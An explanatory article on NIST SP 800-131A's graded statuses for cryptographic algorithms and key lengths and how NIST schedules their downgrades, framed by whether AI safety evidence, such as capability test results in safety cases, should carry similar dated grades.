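# NIST's graded approval statuses for cryptographic algorithms, and whether AI safety evidence should be graded the same way

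## Background: cryptographic algorithms, NIST's guidance and AI safety evidence

In Special Publication 800-131A, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rates the cryptographic algorithms that federal agencies use to protect their data. Each algorithm, at a given key length and for a given purpose, has one of four approval statuses: acceptable, deprecated, disallowed or legacy use. Some ratings are scheduled to drop on a set date. A simple pass or fail would work badly because algorithms weaken over years, agencies need years to replace them, and people still have to read the old data afterwards. People who assess artificial intelligence (AI) have a related problem, since evidence that an AI system is safe also becomes outdated.

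### Encryption, signatures, hash functions and keys

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the right key. A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros) that the algorithm takes as input along with the data. The algorithm is normally public, so secrecy depends on the key alone. For example, anyone can read the specification of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST approves with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. AES is symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts, so the sender and receiver must both already have the key.

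Public-key algorithms use a pair of keys so that two computers can communicate securely without already sharing a secret key. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. The best-known example, RSA, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from their product takes vastly more work. In practice, a web browser uses a public-key algorithm to agree on a new key with a website, then uses that key to encrypt the traffic with a faster algorithm such as AES.

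A digital signature also uses a key pair. The holder of the private key computes a signature on a document, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. Signing usually starts with a hash function, which condenses an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, the hash value. With a good hash function, it is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen hash value, or any two different inputs that produce the same hash value (a collision). Collisions matter because the signer signs the hash value rather than the document. An attacker who can prepare a harmless contract and a ruinous one with the same hash value can get a signature on the harmless contract and attach that signature to the ruinous one.

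NIST's ratings depend on whether an agency is applying protection, such as encrypting or signing new data, or processing data that is already protected, such as decrypting an old file or verifying an old signature. Barker and Roginsky (2019) make this distinction in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, the second revision of SP 800-131A. NIST can forbid an algorithm for new signatures and still let agencies check old ones with it.

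### Security strength

Cryptographers express the strength of an algorithm in bits. A security strength of n bits means that the best known attack takes about 2<sup>n</sup> operations, so each added bit doubles the work. The standard of comparison is a symmetric algorithm for which no attack is faster than trying every key. On average, an attacker finds the right key halfway through the search, so NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* gives the expected time for n bits of security as 2<sup>n−1</sup> × T, where T is the time for one trial encryption and comparison.

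The table compares three security strengths for an attacker who performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. The fastest supercomputers of the mid-2020s run at about that rate if each arithmetic step counts as one operation. Counting this way overstates the attacker's speed, because a single trial encryption takes many steps. The times are for the full 2<sup>n</sup> operations, and the last column gives the RSA key length that NIST matches to each strength.

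| Security strength | Operations | Time at 10<sup>18</sup> a second | RSA key length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 14 days | 1,024 bits |
| 112 bits | 5.2 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 165 million years | 2,048 bits |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 11 trillion years | 3,072 bits |

Going from 80 to 112 bits of strength multiplies the work needed for an attack by 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion. Going from 112 to 128 multiplies it by another 65,536. RSA keys are much longer than AES keys of the same strength because factoring RSA's public number is far quicker than trying every key. The gap widens as strength rises. An RSA key needs 15,360 bits to reach a strength of 256 bits, five times the length needed for 128.

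According to Barker and Roginsky, federal agencies had to use at least 80 bits of security strength when applying protection until 2014, and have had to use at least 112 bits since. That change ruled out new signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys and left 2,048 bits as the usual minimum. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA) in December 2026 suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for systems whose owners cannot yet move to newer algorithms.

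The figure in bits is a maximum. It assumes that software generates the keys with enough randomness and that people handle them by the rules, which NIST concedes often does not happen. A system is also only as strong as its weakest part. If someone encrypts a 256-bit AES key with 128-bit AES to send it, the long key gives at most 128 bits of protection from then on. In a draft revision of the guide, *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), NIST doubts whether one number can describe every kind of algorithm once quantum computers are considered. The draft therefore adds five categories, each comparing the resources needed for an attack with those needed to break a familiar algorithm. The lowest category corresponds to the resources needed to search for a 128-bit AES key. RSA does not reach even that category at any listed key length, because a quantum computer could break it with relatively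 few resources.

### Why an algorithm weakens while its text stays the same

An algorithm's specification can stay the same for decades while the protection it gives declines. Faster computers are the most predictable cause. They don't change the algorithm's strength in bits, but they shorten the time an attack takes. At 10<sup>9</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of a supercomputer in the mid-1980s, 2<sup>80</sup> operations would take 38 million years, compared with two weeks for the attacker in the table.

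New mathematics can lower an algorithm's security strength even when the algorithm hasn't changed. The hash function SHA-1 produces a 160-bit hash value, and finding a collision without a shortcut takes about 2<sup>80</sup> operations, because the exponent is half the output length in bits. Researchers found shortcuts, and NIST now puts SHA-1's security strength for digital signatures below 80 bits.

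Quantum computers would use quantum physics to do certain calculations, including factoring, in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. Longer RSA keys would be a poor defence. NIST has therefore standardised post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist attacks from both kinds of computer. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) sets out how agencies and industry are to move to these algorithms. Federal agencies are due to finish the move by 2035.

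An episode from late 2026 shows most clearly what it means for an algorithm to "weaken". In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so only the estimate of the algorithms' strength had fallen, and an approval status can only be based on that estimate. Two days before the joint statement, prompted by earlier reports from Anthropic and the NSA, NIST (2026) had said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards but that it was urgent for the agency and the wider field to re-evaluate their projections.

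An algorithm can also lose some strength without being broken. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a different result, a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards but poses no practical risk today (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). A label with only two values is poorly suited to recording such a partial loss.

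NIST plans around the algorithm security lifetime, the estimated period during which data protected by an algorithm stays secure. The agency accepts that a new weakness or an unforeseen jump in computing power can end that period early. Once the algorithm fails, an adversary who recorded encrypted traffic years earlier, while the algorithm was still sound, can read it. Replacing the algorithm protects only the data that agencies encrypt from then on.

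### NIST, its publications and whom they bind

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. *Nist Standards*, a guide from the engineers' association IEEE, describes it as a non-regulatory agency, meaning that it writes standards and measures things but does not license or fine anyone. Its most formal documents on computer security are the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), such as FIPS 197, which specifies AES. The Secretary of Commerce must approve each one. Every FIPS has a section on when it is mandatory, and some are not mandatory. Agencies cannot waive those that are. NIST's *FIPS General Information* explains that agency heads could once grant waivers, but that the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) has no provision for them.

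Special Publications are guidelines and recommendations, and they cannot contradict what the Secretary of Commerce has made binding. One of them, SP 800-131A, rates algorithms that NIST has specified elsewhere and specifies none itself. It also contains requirements for federal use, which Barker and Roginsky mark with the word "shall".

The ratings apply to federal agencies protecting sensitive but unclassified information. They don't apply to national security systems, which include classified and military networks, unless the officials in charge of those systems expressly agree. The NSA issues separate guidance for those systems. According to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, FISMA also covers private companies with government contracts and state agencies that run federal programmes such as Medicaid and student loans. Voluntary compliance is common among state governments, regulated industries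 and private organisations in many countries, because they trust NIST's technical judgement. A software maker that wants federal customers also has a commercial reason to build to NIST's list and sell everyone else the same product.

NIST first published SP 800-131A in January 2011. *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2015) replaced that version as Revision 1, and their Revision 2 followed on 21 March 2019. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a draft of Revision 3, proposes a schedule for retiring SHA-1 and discusses raising the minimum strength from 112 to 128 bits. NIST took comments on the draft until 4 December 2024. Revision 2 still appears to be in force. NIST's web page for it listed Revision 3 only as a draft in March 2026, and Encryption Consulting, a firm that sells help with cryptographic migrations, still called Revision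 2 the current final version in August 2026. NIST (2025) proposes to remove the approval time frames from its general key-management guide and refer readers to SP 800-131A instead.

### Safety cases and safety evidence for AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and offshore oil wrote safety cases long before AI developers took up the idea. For an AI model, the main claim might be that releasing it to the public will not give criminals serious new help in breaking into computer networks. The argument could rest on the model's lack of the necessary skill, on safeguards that block harmful requests, or on monitoring that would catch misuse in time. Safety evidence means the test results, audits and monitoring data offered to support such claims.

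Suppose a developer gives a model fifty network-intrusion tasks, sees it fail all of them, and cites the result in a safety case. Six months later, another team gives the same model better tools and more attempts at each task, and it completes twelve. The first report is still accurate, but it no longer supports the claim that the model lacks the skill. This resembles a mathematician finding a new attack on an old algorithm, because only the knowledge of the model has changed. A stronger successor model makes the old result outdated in a different way, since nobody ran the original test on it. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 are a real example. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but a finding that some earlier model could not discover new weaknesses in widely used algorithms would not have applied to the models that did.

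Developers and governments already have some rules on when an AI assessment expires, but nothing as uniform as NIST's statuses. The question here is whether people who rely on safety evidence would manage it better with similar graded, dated statuses than by treating each item as either valid or invalid. The grade would describe what people may currently use an item to support. An ageing test result might stay usable until a fixed date if a named person accepts the risk, or it might serve only to explain a decision already taken. Whether this would work depends partly on whether AI testing has anything comparable to security strength in bits and on who would have the authority to set the grades.

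## The four statuses and what each permits

The 2019 revision of NIST SP 800-131A briefly defines each of the four statuses. Barker and Roginsky reworded all four definitions for the 2024 draft. The table summarizes both versions.

| Status | 2019 revision | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Safe to use, with no security risk currently known if users follow the guidance | Approved for use in line with the guidance |
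| Deprecated | Allowed, but the user must accept some security risk | Allowed, but with some security risk, which the data owner must examine before deciding |
| Disallowed | No longer allowed for applying protection | No longer allowed for the stated purpose |
| Legacy use | Allowed only for processing data that is already protected | The same, but applications should by default trust the data no more than unprotected data |

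### The new meaning of "acceptable"

In the 2019 revision, Barker and Roginsky call an algorithm acceptable if "no security risk is currently known" when people follow the guidance for it. A single published attack can make that claim false. NIST would then have to review the rating without waiting for a scheduled revision, and either lower it or breach its own definition. The 2024 draft's wording doesn't force a review, because it records a decision by NIST and stays accurate until NIST decides otherwise, even if cryptographers find an attack. Readers of the draft's tables can conclude that agencies may use an acceptable algorithm, but they can't infer that it has no known risk.

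The draft's list of changes includes the longer discussion of legacy use but not the new meaning of "acceptable", so NIST's reason for changing the definition can only be guessed. The old definition had probably stopped being accurate. In the 2019 tables, 2,048-bit RSA keys are acceptable for signing, with no end date. Yet in the introduction to the same document, NIST warns that large quantum computers will threaten its approved public-key algorithms, and that 112 bits, the strength of those RSA keys, won't be enough for data that must stay secure for 15 years.

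By 2024 the old definition of "acceptable", which meant free of known risk, fitted even less well. The draft keeps 2,048-bit RSA acceptable through 2030 because its strength "does not appear to be in imminent danger". But Barker and Roginsky also advise prudent users to consider moving to 128-bit security anyway, which suggests that staying with 2,048-bit RSA carries some known risk.

Anthropic's theoretical quantum attack, which slightly weakens two post-quantum standards, shows how the two definitions differ. Under the 2019 definition, NIST would have to decide whether such a slight weakening counts as a known security risk. The draft definition wouldn't require that decision, and the status wouldn't record the weakening.

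The new definition also depends on the word "approved", which in the draft's glossary means roughly that NIST has specified the algorithm in a standard or recommendation, or adopted it from elsewhere. That alone doesn't make an algorithm acceptable. In practice, an algorithm is acceptable when NIST lists it as acceptable. FF3, a method of encrypting short fields such as card numbers, was still part of a NIST recommendation in 2024, yet the draft disallows it. NIST's guidance for product testing can also add acceptable algorithms that no NIST standard specifies.

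### Deprecated, disallowed and legacy use

Agencies may still protect new data with a deprecated algorithm, but somebody has to take on the risk. In 2019 that was the user, who "must accept" it, and the entry for *deprecated* in NIST's online glossary still has this wording. In the draft it is the data owner, the person or organisation responsible for the data. The data owner has to examine the risk first and may well refuse it, whereas a user can accept it unexamined.

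The 2019 definition of "disallowed" covers only applying protection. Read literally, it can't apply to decryption or verification, but the 2019 tables use it that way. KMAC, for example, is an algorithm that uses a secret key to compute a short tag, called a message authentication code, that lets a recipient check that nobody has altered a message. The tables disallow both generating and verifying these tags with keys shorter than 112 bits. The phrase "for the stated purpose" in the draft covers such cases, but the draft's glossary still has the narrower definition.

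Both definitions also contain the words "no longer", which suggests that every disallowed algorithm was once allowed. *SP 800-131A Transitions and Related Implementation Guidance* (Roginsky and Vassilev, 2015), a set of NIST slides, defines "disallowed" more broadly, as every algorithm and key size that doesn't fall into one of the other categories. On that reading, an algorithm that NIST has never assessed has the same status as one that NIST has withdrawn.

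Legacy use allows an agency only to open old files and check old signatures. The draft also says that user interfaces should clearly distinguish the results from data whose protection is still acceptable.

### One algorithm, several statuses

NIST gives an algorithm a status for a particular use, and that status can depend on the key length, other parameters, mode and purpose. Under the draft, SHA-1 would have all four statuses at once until the end of 2030. Its status would be "disallowed" for creating digital signatures and "legacy use" for verifying them. In other applications, it would be "deprecated" for applying protection and "acceptable" for processing data that is already protected. The rules are stricter for signatures because a forger can exploit collisions, while some other uses of a hash function don't require collision resistance.

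A purpose can be as narrow as a single protocol. Roginsky and Vassilev describe an exception that let agencies keep creating RSA signatures with SHA-1 inside TLS and SSH, the protocols that secure web traffic and remote logins, if the RSA key was strong enough. They also warn that a change in one component's status can affect others. When certain older random number generators became disallowed at the end of 2015, the change applied retroactively and affected every algorithm in a product that relied on them for its keys.

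An algorithm's status can depend on its key length. In the draft, RSA keys of at least 2,048 but fewer than 3,072 bits are acceptable for signing through 2030 and deprecated afterwards, while longer keys are acceptable with no end date. Moody and colleagues later published NIST's final post-quantum transition report, in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), public-key algorithms that quantum computers could break will first be deprecated and then, after 2035, disallowed.

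The mode of operation can matter more than the length of the key. AES encrypts 128 bits at a time, and a mode is the procedure for applying it to a longer message. The simplest mode, Electronic Codebook (ECB), encrypts each block separately with the same key. Identical blocks of data therefore produce identical ciphertext, so however long the key is, an eavesdropper can see repetitions, such as the blank areas of an uncompressed scanned page. In the 2019 revision, AES was acceptable with any approved mode, including ECB. Under the draft, ECB would be disallowed for encrypting secret data, even with a 256-bit key, and agencies could use it to decrypt only data encrypted before the new revision came out.

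ECB would remain acceptable for some jobs that don't involve secrecy, such as challenge-response protocols. For example, a door lock might send a random number to a smart card, which encrypts it and returns the result to prove it holds the right key. ECB is ruled out for files because it reveals patterns, but this number isn't secret, and it has no pattern to reveal because it is random and fits in one block.

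FF1's status depends on how many values the data could take. FF1 is a format-preserving mode, which can turn a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number that fits the same database field. In the draft, FF1 is acceptable if the set of possible inputs, called the domain, contains at least one million values, and disallowed if it is smaller. FF1 is therefore acceptable for a six-digit number, which has exactly 1,000,000 possible values, but disallowed for a four-digit PIN, which has only 10,000, even with the same cipher and key. With so few possible values, an attacker who learns enough matching inputs and outputs can fill in much of the conversion table without finding the key.

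### The pairing rule

Most algorithms need one rating for applying protection and another for processing protected data. The 2019 revision has no general rule relating the two ratings, but Barker and Roginsky give one in the draft. If an algorithm is acceptable or deprecated for applying protection, it is acceptable for processing. If it is disallowed for applying protection, its status for processing is legacy use.

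The 2019 tables don't follow this rule. The Triple Data Encryption Algorithm (TDEA, or Triple DES) encrypts each block three times with an older cipher called DES, and its three-key version uses a different key each time. The tables listed three-key TDEA encryption as deprecated, with a ban to follow after 2023, but they already listed decryption as legacy use. Under the draft's rule, decryption would have stayed acceptable until the ban.

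This was intentional. The 2011 tables have the same pattern for 1,024-bit RSA keys, which became deprecated for signing at the start of 2011, at the same time as verification moved to legacy use. In the older tables, then, the rating for processing fell as soon as the algorithm became deprecated, whereas under the draft it falls only when the algorithm becomes disallowed.

In 2019 the difference had little practical effect, since agencies may decrypt data under either rating. It would matter much more under the draft's fuller definition of legacy use. Suppose an official encrypts a file with a deprecated cipher on Monday, after the data owner has accepted the risk, and a colleague decrypts it on Tuesday. If decryption were legacy use, the colleague's software should by default treat the file as no more trustworthy than one that had never been encrypted. Permission to encrypt would then be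 of little use. The pairing rule avoids this problem, but the colleague sees only that decryption is acceptable, not that encrypting with the cipher is deprecated.

Most of the draft's ratings follow the rule. Through 2030, SHA-1 in HMAC, a way of computing message authentication codes with a hash function, is deprecated for generating codes and acceptable for verifying them. After that, generation is disallowed and verification is legacy use. Key wrapping, or encrypting one key with another, is deprecated when an agency combines separate methods for encryption and authentication, but unwrapping such keys is acceptable.

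KMAC is an exception. NIST disallows verification with keys that provide less than 112 bits of strength, which the rule would otherwise make legacy use. According to a footnote, this is because NIST approved KMAC only after 112 bits had become the minimum, so agencies should have no old tags made with weaker keys.

Two other cases are harder to explain. The table disallows FF1 with a small domain and has no separate entry for decryption, so an agency with a database of PINs encrypted this way could decrypt them under the pairing rule but not under the table. The other case involves elliptic curves, the mathematical structures behind a family of public-key algorithms. Agencies may sign with curves that are not on NIST's recommended list if those curves meet the requirements in its product-testing guidance. The draft classifies verification with these curves as legacy use, although under the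 rule it should be acceptable. Both cases look like oversights that NIST could fix in the final version.

### Who carries the risk

In the 2019 revision, a user who finds the risk of a deprecated or legacy-use algorithm too high is to consider it disallowed. The user or the user's organisation must work out how much risk an application and its data can tolerate, and how to reduce that risk. Agencies may be stricter than the assigned status but not more lenient, so none may treat a disallowed algorithm as merely deprecated.

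The clause is stricter in the draft, but also vaguer. If the risk is unacceptable for an application, the algorithm "shall be considered disallowed" there, so an agency that judged the risk too high and used the algorithm anyway would be breaking a rule. But the clause states only that the tolerable level of risk "must be determined", without specifying who determines it. The definition of deprecated algorithms gives that decision to the data owner, while the definition of legacy use doesn't assign it to anyone.

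If a deprecated algorithm fails, the harm often falls on people who didn't choose to use it. If a benefits agency encrypts claimants' medical records with a deprecated cipher and an attacker later reads them, the claimants suffer most of the harm. With signatures, the signer chooses the algorithm, but a forgery deceives the people who rely on the signature. SP 800-131A doesn't require the data owner to inform any of these people, or even to write the decision down.

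NIST has also varied how much it helps users judge the risk. In an appendix to the 2011 guidance on reducing the risks, Barker and Roginsky singled out the signing of public-key certificates, which certify who owns a public key, as a very high-risk use of SHA-1 that people should avoid as far as possible. In the main text, they warned that the risk of signing with 1,024-bit RSA keys would grow as the keys' final date approached, especially for signatures that had to remain valid beyond it. A data owner who accepted the risk in 2011 therefore had reason to reconsider in 2013. By 2019 NIST had removed the appendix but kept the user's duty to judge the risk. The draft restores some advice, mostly about legacy use.

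### The dropped fifth status: restricted

The 2011 guidance had one more status, restricted, which meant that an algorithm was deprecated and that extra limits applied to its use. Only two-key TDEA had this status, for encryption and key wrapping, from 2011 through 2015. Two-key TDEA encrypts each block three times, like the three-key version, but reuses the first key for the last step.

The best known attack on two-key TDEA becomes easier as the attacker collects more unencrypted blocks paired with their ciphertexts. With 2<sup>n</sup> pairs, the security strength is 120 − n bits. NIST's usual figure of 80 bits is based on an attacker with 2<sup>40</sup> pairs. A TDEA block is 64 bits, or 8 bytes, so 2<sup>40</sup> unencrypted blocks take up about 8.8 terabytes.

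During the restricted period, agencies could encrypt no more than 2<sup>20</sup> blocks (about 8.4 megabytes) with the same key. An attacker could then collect at most 2<sup>20</sup> pairs for that key, which left a strength of 120 − 20 = 100 bits. The attack took about a million times as much work as it would have at 80 bits, although the algorithm hadn't changed.

The result was still below the new minimum of 112 bits, so NIST allowed it only as a temporary exception. By the same formula, reaching 112 bits would have meant changing keys after 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 blocks, or about 2 kilobytes, which is impractical for most purposes. NIST made no such exception for SKIPJACK, another cipher with 80 bits of strength, and moved it directly from acceptable to disallowed for encryption at the end of 2010.

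NIST dropped the restricted status because nothing was left in it. In November 2015, Roginsky and Vassilev announced that the category would be removed after the end of the year, when the exception for two-key TDEA expired. The 2019 revision lists the removal of the term among its changes.

Restrictions of this kind continued without the label. In 2019 NIST deprecated three-key TDEA, and also barred agencies from using it to encrypt in new applications or to encrypt more than 2<sup>20</sup> blocks with one set of keys. Under the 2011 definitions, these limits would have made it restricted. They now appeared in the text around the table, where someone who checked only the status would miss them. The simpler list may be worth that drawback, since only one cipher had needed the fifth status.

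The following table shows what each status permits, using the 2024 draft's definitions for the four current statuses and the 2011 definition for "restricted".

| Status | Encrypting or signing new data | Decrypting or verifying older data | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Yes | Yes | Follow the guidance for the algorithm |
| Deprecated | Yes, if the data owner decides to take the risk | Rated separately, normally as acceptable | The data owner must examine the risk first |
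| Disallowed | No | Rated separately, normally as legacy use | The data owner cannot override the ban |
| Legacy use | No | Yes | By default, trust the data no more than unprotected data |
| Restricted (2011–2015) | Yes, within a fixed limit | Rated separately, as legacy use | The user must accept the risk and encrypt at most 2<sup>20</sup> blocks per key |

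## How a downgrade is scheduled

To set an end date for an algorithm, NIST has to estimate when an attack will become affordable and how long agencies will need to replace the algorithm. The first estimate is based on published research and the growth of computing power. The second depends on budgets, software makers and the other organisations whose systems have to keep working with the agencies' systems. If agencies can't replace the algorithm by the date safety requires, NIST can deprecate it for a few years, which lets them keep using it at their own risk.

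### The rising minimum

Many downgrades follow from a rise in the minimum security strength. NIST sets one minimum, in bits, for all new protection and withdraws the algorithms and key lengths that fall below it. In 2005 the agency announced that the minimum would rise from 80 to 112 bits by the end of 2010. Roginsky and Vassilev later gave three reasons: attackers had long since broken DES, with its 56-bit keys; cryptographers had found attacks on SHA-1's collision resistance; and factoring methods had improved. The DES reason is the weakest, because breaking 80-bit security takes about 17 million times as much work as breaking a 56-bit key.

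The minimum didn't rise overnight. In the 2011 guidance, Barker and Roginsky put three years between recommending 112 bits and requiring it.

| Period | Minimum for applying protection |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 80 bits recommended |
| 2011–2013 | 112 bits strongly recommended, 80 bits allowed if the user accepts some risk |
| 2014–2030 | 112 bits required, with a few exceptions |
| From 2031, under the 2024 draft | 128 bits for block ciphers and hash functions, 112 bits deprecated for RSA and other older public-key algorithms |

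The increase in required security strength planned for 1 January 2031 will barely affect block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks. AES keys are at least 128 bits long, and the only other approved block cipher, TDEA, is already disallowed for encryption. The increase will mostly affect hash functions and message authentication codes. Barker and Roginsky's 2024 draft disallows generating these codes after 2030 with keys that provide less than 128 bits of strength.

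### Signing with 1,024-bit RSA keys

When NIST chose the end of 2010 as the deadline for 80-bit signatures, it expected that by then someone would have broken 1,024-bit RSA keys or come dangerously close. It based this forecast on academic research and on the improvements it expected in computer speed and factoring.

Factoring improved more slowly than that. In an appendix to the 2011 guidance, Barker and Roginsky report that nobody factored a 768-bit RSA number until December 2009, and that doing so took six months on highly sophisticated equipment. The team that did it estimated that a 1,024-bit number would be a thousand times harder, which would mean about 500 years on the same equipment. Barker and Roginsky concluded that it would probably be another six or seven years before anyone could realistically factor one. This was still a cautious forecast, because the time needed would have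 to halve every seven or eight months to fall from 500 years to six months in that period.

They also said more time was needed because some widely used protocols still required 1,024-bit RSA keys. NIST therefore moved the final date to 31 December 2013 and rated signing with these keys as deprecated from the start of 2011. Agencies had eight years' notice, counting from 2005, but NIST published the final text with the new date in January 2011, just after the original deadline.

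Only one of the two reasons, the slow progress in factoring, meant that the risk was lower than NIST had thought. The protocols would have needed the old keys even if the risk had been higher. NIST also gave the same three years to elliptic-curve keys of 160 to 223 bits, although a factoring record is poor evidence about their security, which doesn't depend on factoring.

Public records would also miss any factorization done in secret. An intelligence agency with a thousand times as much equipment could in principle have factored a 1,024-bit number in six months, and it would have had no reason to announce the result. As far as public research shows, though, factoring progressed more slowly than even the revised forecast predicted. By 2020, the largest RSA number publicly factored was 829 bits long.

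### Encrypting with three-key TDEA

Three-key TDEA has a security strength of 112 bits, enough to meet the minimum through 2030, but NIST retired it seven years before that. NIST announced the plan in 2017, and in the 2019 revision Barker and Roginsky deprecated the cipher from the day of publication, 21 March 2019, through 31 December 2023. The same end date applied to its other protective uses, such as wrapping keys and generating random bits. Agencies had more than six years' notice, and NIST kept to the date. The 2024 draft lists TDEA encryption as disallowed.

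Barker and Roginsky don't give a reason in the 2019 revision, but the accompanying limit of 2<sup>20</sup> blocks per key bundle (the three keys the cipher uses together) suggests one. TDEA encrypts data in blocks of only 64 bits. In a common mode called CBC, software combines each block of data with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it. If two ciphertext blocks under the same keys are identical, an eavesdropper can work out how the two blocks of data differ. An attacker who already knows one of them, perhaps because it comes from a standard web header, can read the other.

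The chance of such a match grows roughly with the square of the amount of data. For 2<sup>k</sup> blocks there are about 2<sup>2k−1</sup> pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2<sup>−64</sup>. After 2<sup>32</sup> blocks, or 34 gigabytes, the chance of at least one match is about 40 per cent. After 2<sup>20</sup> blocks, or 8.4 megabytes, it is about 2<sup>−25</sup>, or one in 34 million. In 2016 researchers demonstrated such an attack, known as Sweet32, on encrypted web traffic. The security strength in bits doesn't reflect this weakness, because the attacker doesn't need the key.

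During the deprecated period, agencies could encrypt with TDEA only in existing applications. Without this limit, an agency could have installed a new TDEA system in 2022 and then had to replace it by the end of 2023. The ban on new applications kept the number of systems awaiting conversion from growing while agencies worked through the old ones. Agencies still had to decide whether, for example, a major new release of an old payment program counted as a new application. NIST can also make exceptions, because the 2019 ban applies "unless specifically allowed by other NIST guidance".

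### SHA-1 and the 224-bit hash functions

NIST is retiring SHA-1 in two stages, by use. Digital signatures came first because they depend on collision resistance. In 2011, Barker and Roginsky deprecated signing with SHA-1 through 2013 and disallowed it afterwards, the same schedule as for 1,024-bit RSA keys. They knew of reported attacks on SHA-1 but treated its strength for signatures as 80 bits "for the purpose of discussion". SHA-1 therefore stayed on the timetable for 80-bit algorithms, although its real strength was probably lower.

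SHA-1 stayed acceptable for other purposes, and the 2019 revision still accepts it for applications that don't require collision resistance. In December 2022, NIST announced that it would end these uses too by 31 December 2030. Under the 2024 draft, applying protection with SHA-1 would be deprecated through that date and disallowed afterward.

The draft sets the same end date for the hash functions with a 224-bit output (SHA-224, SHA-512/224 and SHA3-224). These functions haven't weakened, but the minimum collision resistance will rise to 128 bits and they provide only 112. Functions with the next output size, 256 bits, provide exactly 128.

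Barker and Roginsky ask reviewers of the draft whether the 2030 date for the 224-bit functions would place an unacceptable burden on implementers or users, but they don't ask this about SHA-1. The difference makes sense because NIST rated SHA-224 acceptable for every purpose a few years ago, and no attack since then has given people who chose it a reason to replace it.

A single end date for SHA-1 goes further than the collision attacks require, because some uses, such as HMAC, don't depend on collision resistance the way signatures do. But a software maker that can delete SHA-1 entirely no longer has to check that nobody is calling it for the wrong purpose.

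The actual deprecation period may be short. The 2019 revision still appears to be in force in December 2026, so SHA-224 is formally acceptable and its deprecation period hasn't begun. If NIST published the final revision in mid-2027, agencies would have about three and a half years of deprecation before the ban. They have had the draft since October 2024, but a cautious budget office may not pay for a migration while the revision is only a draft.

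### The security-life rule

An end date applies to the day someone encrypts the data, but the data usually has to stay secret for much longer. NIST's general key-management guide therefore advises agencies to choose algorithms and key sizes they expect to remain secure for the data's entire security life, the period for which it needs protection. In the 2019 revision, Barker and Roginsky give the example of data with a security life of 15 years, for which 112 bits of strength won't be enough because the 15 years extend beyond 2030.

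The last safe day to encrypt is therefore the end date minus the security life. For data that must stay secret for 15 years and an end date of 31 December 2030, that day was 31 December 2015, more than three years before Barker and Roginsky published the example. For five-year data, it was the end of 2025. An agency that encrypts data with 112-bit protection in December 2026 can count on about four years of secrecy.

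Two agencies can use the same acceptable algorithm on the same day and face different risks, for example if one is encrypting a press release due out on Friday and the other is encrypting a patient's medical history. The algorithm's status doesn't reflect this difference, so each data owner has to work out when to stop using the algorithm based on how long the data must stay secret. Waiting until the algorithm becomes disallowed is too late for the medical history, because an adversary may have copied the ciphertext years earlier.

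The rule also limits the use of longer RSA keys. Data encrypted in 2026 with a 15-year security life has to stay secret until 2041, six years after 2035, when NIST plans to disallow RSA at any length. A 3,072-bit RSA key is therefore no better suited to protecting this data than a 2,048-bit one, even though it meets the future 128-bit minimum. Barker and Roginsky expect all three AES key lengths to stay secure for the foreseeable future, even against quantum computers. An agency with long-lived secrets can therefore keep AES, but it needs a post-quantum method for exchanging the AES keys.

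### From two steps to one

For several years, NIST had planned to strengthen public-key cryptography in two steps. On 1 January 2031, agencies would move from 112 to 128 bits of security, for instance by replacing 2,048-bit RSA keys with 3,072-bit ones. Later, they would replace RSA with post-quantum algorithms. In the 2024 draft, Barker and Roginsky propose skipping the move to 128 bits. Signing and key exchange at 112 bits would be deprecated after 2030 instead of disallowed, and agencies would adopt post-quantum algorithms as soon as feasible.

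The main reason is that post-quantum replacements now exist. NIST released the first standards for them in August 2024, two months before the draft. Under the old plan, an agency would have replaced keys and certificates, and perhaps some hardware, to reach 128 bits by 2031. A quantum computer could break the new keys too, so the agency would then have had to repeat much of the work. Barker and Roginsky want to prevent this wasted effort, and they see no imminent danger to 112-bit keys.

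This reasoning doesn't apply to block ciphers and hash functions, and NIST has kept the 2031 date for them. Quantum computers threaten these algorithms much less, so nobody is planning a second replacement that would make the first one wasteful.

By skipping a step, NIST accepts the risk that someone will find a way to break 112-bit keys on ordinary computers before agencies have finished the move. Agencies on 128-bit keys would have had some margin, though a large enough mathematical advance might break those keys too. If attacks on 112-bit strength become viable, Barker and Roginsky write, agencies will have to move to 128 bits after all. They would then have to rush a change that the old plan gave them years to make.

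NIST's 2026 transition report limits this exposure for the most important systems. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that federal high-value assets, high-impact systems and other prioritised systems must adopt quantum-resistant methods of exchanging keys by 31 December 2030, so the deprecated period will not apply to their key exchange. Lower-risk systems may move later and are the most likely to be using 112-bit keys in 2032.

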